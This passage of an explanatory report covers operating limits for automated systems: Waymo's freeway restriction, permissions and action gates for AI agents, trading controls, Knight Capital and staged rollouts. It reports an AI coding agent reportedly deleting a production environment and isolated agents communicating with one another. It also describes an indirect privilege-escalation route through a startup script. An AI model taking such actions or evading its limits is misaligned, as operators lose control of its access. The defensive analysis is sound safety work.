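California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, restricted Waymo's freeway driving on November 11. A spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. He said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed May 18.

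The DMV singled out two incidents. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. These are probably among the eight entries in Waymo's own count, in which case the three on November 9 were a separate failure.

In the other incident, on November 6, a Waymo car tried to get past patrol cars that were holding back all the traffic behind them on Interstate 280, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down, and Rivers reports that the Waymo had briefly driven onto the shoulder. A traffic break is probably among the harder boundaries for software to recognise, since it moves along the road and isn't on any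 map.

The DMV could restrict only driverless freeway driving because a permit can carry conditions. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV attached the restriction to Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. Passenger rides on ordinary streets and freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel continued. Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter notes that the DMV has set no date for a decision.

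The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. At the time, Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and had offered freeway service in five.

A regulator that can remove one kind of road from the domain can act on early warnings. If the DMV's only choice had been to stop all of Waymo's driving or none of it, it would have had to weigh a handful of entries without a collision against every Waymo ride in the state, and it might well have waited until somebody got hurt. The drawback of the restriction is that some trips that would have used a freeway now take streets with more pedestrians and cyclists.

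On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one of them concerning closed freeway lanes. Waymo owns the fleet and can change its software remotely, so no one has to bring a car to a workshop. At the end of November, Waymo was still developing a fix for the freeway problem and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, much as it had dealt with floods.

The other recall concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Some cars failed to stay stopped when an officer signalled them to, and Waymo corrected the software before it filed the recall. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the normal rules and follow an officer's instructions. In those situations, a car can't rely on a green light alone to decide whether it may go.

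### Whether the school-bus fix worked

A stopped school bus with flashing red lights also creates a temporary boundary. Waymo's difficulties with it began with an ordinary software update in August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

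The features had caused no such trouble before, and Waymo hadn't widened the operating domain. A change to one part of the software altered how the car behaved at a boundary it had previously stayed within. Anyone who relies on an operating domain therefore has to retest its boundaries after each update, even to parts of the software that seem unrelated.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault, the first on September 25. It knew of no collisions. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* adds that the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 incidents to NHTSA. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025, and filed the recall in December.

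A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the fix. This may be weak evidence that the fix was inadequate, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards could be several times as long. Even if the fix made each encounter with a bus much safer, most of the incidents could still have happened after it.

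The total number of incidents would help, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that it is hidden in the public version. The same blog reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. This is mildly reassuring, although a car can pass a bus without being cited. At the least, the fix didn't end the problem, and the query will have to establish whether the later incidents have the same cause.

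### Why the vehicle counts differ

News reports differ on how many Waymo cars these actions affected, mostly because their figures measure different things.

| Action | Vehicles | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation driverless cars running the software releases from August 20 until the fix |
| Flood recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation driverless cars, up to April 20 |
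| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving, up to May 19 |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars in NHTSA's review of the 2025 fix |
| Two recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 each | Apparently the whole driverless fleet, fifth and sixth generation |

The construction-zone figure is larger than the flood figure despite excluding the sixth generation, probably because Waymo added cars in the month between the two cut-off dates. The query covers 172 fewer cars than the recall it concerns, perhaps because Waymo has since retired some.

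The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, notes one report that put the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles. This is the same as the June figure, so somebody probably copied it from the earlier recall. Rivers's figure of 4,488 is better because it comes from the new filings.

### Permissions for software agents

Under an old rule in software engineering called *least privilege*, each program should have only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. For example, an agent that diagnoses faults in the checkout service needs to read that service's logs, but it doesn't need to delete servers or access the payments service.

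The rule works only if the agent has its own credentials, the digital keys that prove its identity. Agents often run under the account of the engineer who started them. The cloud platform then treats the agent's commands as the engineer's, so if the engineer can delete a database, the agent can too. A separate identity lets the company give the agent less access than its staff, tell their actions apart in the records, and cancel the agent's access without locking anyone out.

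A system with several agents may need more than one identity. Azure SRE Agent's subordinate agents can share an identity even when their approval settings differ. They then have the same permissions, so an autonomous agent can technically do anything a supervised one can.

Companies also separate production, the system customers use, from a test environment, a copy that no customer depends on. An agent can have much more freedom in the copy. But the separation protects people only if credentials for the test environment don't work in production. If they do, a command meant for the test environment may run in production because of one wrong word, a mistake that an agent or a tired engineer can easily make.

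Trading has close equivalents to these limits. A brokerage key can allow trades but not withdrawals, and an account with simulated money can serve as the test environment. AllPath's second account, which could not place orders, had something like read-only access. In driving, the nearest thing to a test environment is a car with a specialist behind the wheel, which is how Waymo still tests on freeways. This separates testing from real operation much less well, because the car shares the road with the public.

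Companies often fail to apply least privilege, probably because it is inconvenient. An agent with narrow permissions will sometimes find the right repair but be unable to make it, perhaps during an outage. Temporary access that expires after an hour is a better compromise than leaving broad access in place just in case, provided that the agent can't grant itself the temporary access.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

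A December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, shows what can happen when an agent has more access than intended. The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about the cause.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the newspaper's account, based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make some changes. Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage that mainly affected China. Amazon employees also told the newspaper that AI tools were central to at least one other recent disruption.

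Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and calls the claim about a second event entirely false. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, but the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", which Amazon considers a problem with access control rather than AI autonomy.

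The newspaper's account and Amazon's reply are largely compatible. Amazon did not say in its reply whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, so that detail comes only from the newspaper's unnamed sources. If Kiro did choose to, it could delete the environment only because the engineer's role allowed it.

Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage. But excess permissions are more dangerous with an agent than with a script, even if the agent is no more error-prone than an engineer. A script runs only the commands somebody wrote into it, and most engineers would hesitate to delete an environment to make a change. An agent chooses among all the actions available to it, so it can use a permission that sat unused for years.

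By Amazon's account, people thought the role allowed less than it did, and the access-control system enforced the role as written rather than the boundary they intended. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. This puts a human decision at the edge of the domain. Such decisions come up far less often than prompts for every command, so people are less likely to approve them out of habit.

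### Agents that work around their limits

Mitchell and colleagues warned that even correct permissions may not contain a capable agent, and there is now some evidence that agents get past barriers their operators trusted. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating with one another.

An agent must not be able to alter its own limits. An instruction such as "do not touch production" doesn't meet this standard, because it works only if the model follows it. A separate program has to enforce the limit, running under credentials that the agent can't access.

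Direct changes to an agent's access are fairly easy to block, but the agent may still widen its access indirectly. Suppose an agent has no administrative powers but can edit the script that a server runs when it starts. If the server runs that script as an administrator, the agent can add a line that creates an administrator key, restart the server, and use the key. Each step is within the agent's permissions, but together they give it control of the whole system.

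To find out what an agent can reach, an engineer has to list its permissions, add whatever new access each one makes possible, and repeat until nothing new appears. The final list is the agent's true operating domain, and it may be much longer than the first. The search should include other agents, because an agent that can send requests to a more powerful one may be able to use that agent's access. Even a careful search can miss a flaw in the access-control software, so a company would be unwise to rely on one boundary to prevent the loss of its most valuable data.

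A driverless car can't edit its permit, but it can enter a closed lane by mistake, because the software that drives the car also judges whether the lane is closed. When a closure is too recent to appear on any map, the limit depends entirely on that judgment. Waymo and the DMV could remove this dependence only by keeping the car off the freeway altogether.

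## Checking each action before it takes effect

A separate program can do part of the checking for many actions, although a car has to determine for itself whether a lane is closed. An *action gate* is a check outside the decision-making model that accepts or rejects each proposed action before it takes effect. The access-control program that blocks a command to restart a payments server is a simple gate, because it only compares an identity and a command with a list. If an agent is allowed to buy shares, a list like that can't stop it from buying far too many. To prevent that, the gate also needs amounts, prices and a record of what the agent has already done.

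### How a gate decides

DX Research Group's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), separates proposing an action from having the authority to carry it out. The model may propose, but fixed software outside it decides whether the exact order that will go to the market is permitted. Such a gate works in five steps:

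1. The model submits a proposal in a fixed format, with a separate field for the account, the action, the share, the quantity and the highest acceptable price.
2. The gate rejects the proposal if a field is missing or contains something impossible, such as a negative quantity.
3. The gate fetches the current state itself, including balances, holdings, prices and orders still waiting. If the data are missing or too old, it rejects the proposal.
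4. It works out what the state would be if the action succeeded in full, and compares the result with every limit.
5. If the action passes, the gate counts it towards the limits and sends exactly what it checked. If not, it rejects the action or substitutes a safe one.

Suppose a trading agent may hold at most $5,000 in any one company. It owns $2,000 of a company's shares and proposes to buy 25 more at up to $80 each, which would bring the total to $4,000. But the gate finds an earlier unfilled order for another $1,500. If both orders go through, the agent will hold $5,500, so the gate rejects the new one. It could instead substitute an order for 18 shares, for a total of $4,940.

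Substituting a smaller order for the one the agent proposed can be risky in trading. If the original order was meant to offset a bet elsewhere, the smaller one leaves part of that bet uncovered, so rejecting the order outright is usually better. Rejecting an infrastructure agent's action leaves the server as it was. But a moving car keeps moving whether or not the gate accepts the next steering command, so its gate always needs another action ready.

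The fixed format matters because a gate can only check what a proposal contains. A command such as "python3 setup.py" does not show what the file will do. A second model can review such commands, as in Claude Code, but it sometimes gets them wrong. Fixed limits are more reliable where they apply.

### A simpler controller in reserve

In *runtime assurance*, a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by to take over from a complex one that they can't verify. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The complex controller normally runs the system, while a monitor checks at short intervals whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over at the next check. If it might be unable to, the monitor switches to the simple controller immediately.

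Suppose a server hall must stay below 30°C, and the simple controller runs all the cooling at full power. In the worst case, the temperature rises by 0.5°C a minute, and full cooling takes four minutes to stop the rise, which adds 2°C. If the monitor checks once a minute, the hall can warm by another 0.5°C before it reacts, so it has to switch to the simple controller at 27.5°C. With a check every five minutes, it would have to switch at 25.5°C, and the complex controller would have less room to save energy.

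This design spares engineers from proving anything about the complex controller, which might be a large neural network. But they still have to verify the simple controller and the monitor, and the guarantee depends on accurate worst-case figures and working sensors. If a thermometer sticks at 24°C, for example, the monitor never switches to the simple controller, however high the actual temperature rises.

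A trading program can stop sending orders, but the firm can still lose money on shares it already holds, and no simple controller can guarantee a price at which to sell them. Trading firms therefore rely more heavily on blocking bad orders before they reach the market.

### The checks that trading law requires

In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). The European counterpart for firms that trade by algorithm is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6.

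| What the check covers | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | Reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold | Set market and credit risk limits, and block orders that risk compromising the firm's own thresholds |
| Price | Reject orders outside appropriate price limits | Apply price collars to single orders and over a period |
| Size | Reject orders outside appropriate size limits | Set a maximum value and a maximum volume for each order |
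| Repetition | Reject orders that look like duplicates | Limit the number of messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee re-enables it |
| Permission | Block securities that a person may not trade, and admit only approved people and accounts | Block orders from traders who lack permission for that instrument |
| Other legal requirements | Block orders that don't meet every requirement that applies before entry | No separate item in the list of pre-trade controls |

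The American rule also requires brokers to send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year.

A broker must keep the financial checks under its direct and exclusive control, so neither an LLM agent trading in a customer's account nor the customer may switch them off. But these checks exist to limit the broker's exposure, so protecting the customer requires a separate limit. If an agent loses all $20,000 in an account without borrowing, the broker loses nothing, and the agent may never trigger the capital threshold.

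After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed how firms applied these checks. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms had them, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust.

ESMA's non-binding briefing distinguishes *hard blocks* from *soft blocks*. A soft block is a warning that a trader can dismiss. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader can override it at the desk or get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. The distinction probably matters even more for an AI agent, since splitting the order is an obvious thing to try after a rejection.

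Trading programs also split orders legitimately, to avoid moving the price. ESMA expects firms to check the large "parent" order as well as the small "child" orders, and to keep a running total of the child orders in case the program gets stuck in a loop, as Knight Capital's did.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure back nine years:

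1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in SMARS, its program for splitting customers' orders and sending the pieces to exchanges. It left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg, which no longer had a working way to stop.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new SMARS code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on August 1. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
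4. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares Knight had already traded.
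6. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg there too.

In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders on the market, which resulted in more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 for each customer order. The 4 million figure is the SEC's count of trades, though some accounts give it as the number of orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10.2 million per minute.

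Knight had several controls, but none of them checked orders between SMARS and the exchanges. One kept order prices within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening auction. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. Managers saw the position growing on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't display the limit or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

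An enforced capital limit would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. The purchases and short sales together came to $6.65 billion, so the position grew by about $148 million a minute on average. At that rate it would have reached $2 million in under a second. Knight lost about 7% of its position's value, and the same percentage of $2 million is about $140,000. Even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds, with a loss of perhaps $7 million.

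These are rough estimates, since the orders didn't arrive at a steady rate and the account also held other positions. The limit would have had to count orders still waiting, which Knight's existing position limits did not, and add purchases and short sales together. The difference between purchases and short sales was only $350 million by the end, so a $100 million limit on that difference might have taken 13 minutes to trip.

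jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* disputes part of the SEC's case. The blog considers the untested change in 2005 the biggest failure, and doubts that SMARS should have needed checks of its own. Code that only other code calls doesn't normally repeat checks, it argues, just as every routine in a program doesn't ask for the user's password again.

The comparison is weak because SMARS turned one order into many, so checks on incoming orders couldn't cover the orders it sent out. Proper testing in 2005 would probably have prevented this failure. But comparing the shares leaving SMARS with the shares customers had ordered would have caught any fault that made it send too many.

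Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and Knight had concluded that it complied. In its assessment, Knight mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### DX Terminal Pro's 3,505 agents

Power Peg followed fixed rules, whereas DX Terminal Pro used LLM agents to trade real money, with a gate that checked their actions before they took effect. DX Research Group ran it for 21 days from February 2026. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), who work for the company, give the operator's own account of the design and results in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*.

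Each of 3,505 users put ether in a separate vault for one agent to trade. The agents could trade it for 12 memecoins, joke-themed cryptocurrencies that people mostly buy to speculate. Roughly every five minutes, each agent received market data, its portfolio and its user's instructions, and had to choose whether to buy, sell or observe. Users could change the instructions, pause the agent or withdraw spare ether, but they couldn't choose ordinary trades. Altogether the agents took about 300,000 actions on the blockchain and traded about $20 million.

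Software outside the model enforced the hard limits. Before each trade went through, it compared the token with a list and checked the vault's balance, the size of the trade, and how far the price could slip. The agents' credentials let them swap tokens but not withdraw money or change settings.

Other controls were only *prompted preferences*, text that the model read before deciding. Users set five sliders from 1 to 5 for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification, and could add a strategy in their own words. The agents generally followed the sliders during the live run, spending about 2% of their available ether per trade on the lowest trade-size setting and about 95% on the highest.

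But nothing forced the model to follow a preference. In one round of tests before launch, the designers specified how often, at minimum, agents should observe at each activity setting. The model treated these loose guides as targets, and agents on the highest setting traded less often than those on the middle one (8.3% of turns versus 10.7%). Replacing the numbers with comparative wording restored the intended order.

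The hard limit on trade size was also weaker than it sounds. Users could set it between 5% and 100% of the available ether, and at 100% it hardly limited anything. Even at 5%, it applied to each trade separately, so an agent that spent 5% of its remaining ether at each of 12 turns in an hour would have spent 46% of the ether it started with. The waiting times meant to discourage rapid trading were in the prompt.

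Most of the failures that Barton and colleagues describe would have passed the gate. In one test population, 57% of sell decisions relied on rules the agents had invented, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The gate would not have rejected these sales, because the agent owned the token and the order was valid. The designers removed law-like wording from the prompt, told the model to treat its earlier decisions as context rather than precedent, and forbade it to invent rules. The share fell to 3%. Both figures come from pre-launch tests in which another model labelled the agents' reasoning, so they don't measure how often live agents invented rules.

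Small changes to the prompt could have large effects. When the designers moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In the affected tests, fees became the main reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade. Putting the fee next to typical daily price movements brought that share below 10%. In another test, agents sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours as a token's price crashed, although people who kept the token would receive compensation.

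In the live run, 99.9% of submitted trades settled, meaning that the blockchain carried them out. This figure excludes proposals that were malformed or that the gate rejected, so it isn't the share of the agents' decisions that succeeded. It also doesn't measure whether the trades were wise. If an agent buys a token and sells it five minutes later at the same price, both trades settle, but the agent loses about 4.5% of the money to fees.

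The owners' results were much less impressive. Barton and colleagues found that most owners in every active group they compared did not finish in profit. The most successful group was the 87 owners who used the sliders and written strategies but never the chat, and only 41% of them made a profit. DX Research Group acknowledges in its submission that the run showed feasibility, not universal safety or investment performance.

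### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose rules that could serve as a gate for driving. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), translates the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas that software can check. The simplest one gives the distance a car must keep from the car in front:

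*d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* that of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to *B*. The rear car takes time *t* to respond and might accelerate at up to *a* in the meantime, then brakes at *b* or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels. (If the answer is negative, the required distance is zero.)

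Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car:

- At its starting speed, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres while it responds.
- Accelerating adds ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres and raises its speed to 21 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres.
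- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres, or roughly two seconds of driving. If the gap falls below this, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again. This resembles runtime assurance, with braking as the simple controller. The car calculates a limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses formal verification, a way of proving properties of programs mathematically, to analyse these rules for cars following each other and cars meeting head-on.

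The proof holds only if other drivers behave as the formula assumes. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 45.4 metres, so 40.4 metres may not be enough. Assuming the front car could stop instantly would raise the distance to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and want regulators to set reasonable values. Their formula also assumes the front car doesn't reverse and the rear car can always brake at 4 m/s², which it may not be able to do on ice.

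The gate also relies on the sensors' measurements being correct. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but the sensors report 20, the gate will accept a gap 11 metres shorter than the required 51.3 metres. If the sensors miss the car, the gate can't calculate a required gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately, and propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. That helps less if fog or glare affects both systems at once.

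### Google's cooling controller

The controller that took over Google's data-centre cooling in 2018 is an early example of a learned system whose actions are checked before they take effect. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind started in 2016 with a system that only recommended settings. The 2018 version applied settings directly, while operators supervised.

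ITWeb reported that every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It chose the actions that would use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked them again. This second check is valuable because it didn't depend on the cloud software that had chosen the actions. ITOps Times counted eight safety mechanisms. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* reports an improvement of 12% at first and around 30% after nine months.

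DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane, a building-management systems provider, on cooling two commercial facilities. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments. The controllers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a similar project by the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and the Vector Institute.

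*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane results as coming from two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not classify Google's original system as reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source.

According to the survey, software can guarantee a constraint on an action, such as keeping a chiller's temperature setting within a fixed range, but can only predict whether a future sensor reading will stay within its limit. This distinction applies to gates in general. A gate might accept a setting that is within range, and the hall could still overheat because a pump fails or demand rises faster than expected. The system therefore also needs local controls that keep monitoring conditions after the gate has approved the action.

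A cooling controller's actions are relatively easy to check because they are mostly settings with known ranges. An LLM agent that can run any command on a cloud platform may need a different check for every kind of command, and some commands will start programs whose effects no fixed rule can predict.

### What gets through the gate

A gate that works perfectly will still accept a bad decision if the action is within its limits. AllPath's code checks may have done this with the rules its operator later removed. In DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 agents bought the same token within an hour, and the gate checked each purchase separately. A car could keep a perfect following distance while driving through a closed lane.

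Adding more rules helps only up to a point. A rule could require every sale to cite an instruction from the user, which would stop agents from citing rules that don't exist, but it couldn't check whether the instruction was a sensible reason to sell at that moment. To check that, the gate would have to assess the market about as well as the agent does, and its assessments could also be wrong. A limit on total losses is usually more useful because it caps the cost of bad judgment even when the gate can't detect it.

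The limits themselves may be wrong, as AllPath's position limits were. The law doesn't specify the right numbers. Mondaq, summarising guidance from SEC staff in 2014, notes that choosing a capital threshold requires "reasonable business judgment". Firms have a reason to choose generous thresholds, since every false rejection may lose them a profitable trade. ESMA therefore expects them to document how they chose their limits and record how often each one blocks an order. If a limit never blocks one, it may be well chosen or too high to ever stop anything.

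When firms revise their limits after an accident, they also need to check their other systems. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes. Knight changed the controls on that system but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and one of them, SMARS, malfunctioned ten months later.

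A limit can also be too strict. A gate that blocks every order once an account reaches its capital limit also blocks the sales that would bring the account back under the limit. A better gate would still accept orders that reduce the position. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, if risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it. An agent trading overnight may have nobody available to do either, so its limits have to let it reduce risk on its own.

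## Keeping one error from spreading

Any gate will let some wrong actions through, so the damage also depends on how far their effects spread. Errors spread in four main ways, and engineers have a different barrier for each.

| How the error spreads | Example | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| One system repeats it at machine speed | A program sends the same order thousands of times | *Rate limit*: a cap on actions in a given time |
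| Every unit runs the same software | An update makes every car misread the same sign | *Staged rollout*: update a few units first and extend only if measurements stay acceptable |
| Many systems depend on one component | Twenty services use one database | *Partitions*: separate copies that share as little as possible |
| Systems react to one another | One program's selling lowers the price, so others sell too | *Circuit breaker*: an automatic pause when a measurement crosses a threshold |

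### Repetition and rate limits

Control software for a website with twenty servers could discard all of them because of a single network fault. Limiting it to two servers every ten minutes would leave eighteen running while an engineer investigated. The limit also slows recovery from real failures. If eight servers have died, replacing them takes at least half an hour.

The limit should apply to the effects of commands rather than their number. A limit of one command a minute gives no protection if a single command can delete a database.

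Repetition is most dangerous when a mistake also corrupts the system's own records, because each later cycle then starts from false information. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LLM trading agents by replaying a month of real prices for about 100 large American shares. Each agent started with $5,000 of pretend money, and the researchers introduced one fault at a time.

In one test, researchers falsified only the holdings shown to the agents. One agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, kept selling because the false data kept showing that it owned shares. The test allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), so the agent's sales became a growing bet against a rising market. It lost 61% of its money, compared with a 0.9% gain without the fault.

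A fault made a more flexible agent always see a holding of zero in one stock, so it kept buying more. Because the stock's price happened to rise, the agent gained 9.8%, compared with 7.8% without the fault, and an owner who looked only at returns would have preferred the faulty version.

These simulations covered a single month without trading fees, and the faults were deliberate. But AllPath recorded trades that never took place after its broker's system returned a misleading message, so recorded holdings can also be wrong without an attacker. In TradeTrap, the true record of trades stayed correct. A gate that checked orders against that record, rather than the agent's version, could have stopped the selling once the shares ran out, while a daily cap on orders would only have slowed the loss.

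### How long to wait in a staged rollout

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and installs an update on 1% of them, then 10%, then all. The update contains a fault that makes a machine fail after 20 minutes. Monitoring needs another 5 minutes to confirm the failures and stop the rollout, so it stops at minute 25. (These numbers are invented.)

| Wait at each stage | Machines with the faulty update at minute 25 | Time to reach every machine if nothing fails |
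|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 20 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 100 | 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 60 minutes |

All three rollouts use the same stages and differ only in waiting time. With 10-minute waits, the last 900 machines receive the update just as the first ten fail. Engineers might still restore the old version on some machines before those fail too, but the rollout has not stopped the faulty update from reaching every machine. To confine the fault to the first ten machines, the wait has to be longer than the time a machine takes to fail plus the time someone takes to notice.

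The company doesn't know the first of those times in advance. If the update slowly uses up memory and makes each machine fail after three days, it will pass every 30-minute stage. The company will then have only an hour between the failure of the first ten machines and the failure of the last 900.

A rare fault can also get through because the early stages of a rollout include too few hours of operation to reveal it. Suppose the update causes one failure per 10,000 hours of operation. Running it on ten machines for half an hour and then on 100 machines for another half hour gives 55 machine-hours, so the chance of seeing the fault before the full rollout is about 0.5%. Once all 1,000 machines have the update, one fails every ten hours on average.

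Some faults appear only at large scale. Suppose an update makes each machine in a fleet of 1,000 send twice as many requests to a shared database. Updating ten machines raises the load by 1%, and updating 100 raises it by 10%. The database may handle both increases easily but fail when the whole fleet is updated and the load doubles.

Waiting longer between stages helps catch faults that take time to appear, and making the early stages larger helps catch rare ones, but both delay the update. The delay matters if the update fixes a security flaw that attackers already know about.

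For LLM agents, a change to the prompt should be treated like a change to the code. In DX Terminal Pro's tests, moving one sentence about fees drastically changed the agents' reasoning. A company that made such a change in every customer's agent at once would have no unchanged agents to compare them with.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Rolling out changes to a system in stages does not contain a fault already in a component everything else uses. On October 19 and 20, 2025, such a fault disrupted Amazon Web Services for more than fourteen hours. The details come from Amazon's post-mortem, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The programs involved were ordinary automation, not AI.

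DynamoDB is a database service that customers and many other AWS services use. To reach it in the Northern Virginia region, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's address book, and gets the addresses of load balancers. AWS updates these addresses automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers to use and each one's share of traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. AWS runs the copies in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one copy fails.

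The outage began when two Enactors raced:

1. One Enactor started to apply a plan. It checked once, at the beginning, that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The second Enactor began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
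4. At the same time, the slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check was out of date by then.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now the one in use. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, every address for the service disappeared.

The next plan should have filled the empty record, but deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply a new one. Engineers had to repair it by hand. They traced the problem to DNS in 50 minutes and restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m.

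Running three Enactors protected AWS against losing a data centre, but it also made this fault possible, because all three wrote to the same record and could race each other. Action gates can have the same weakness. If a gate checks an account's balance and sends the order ten seconds later, another order may have spent the money in between. A safer design performs the check and the change in one indivisible step.

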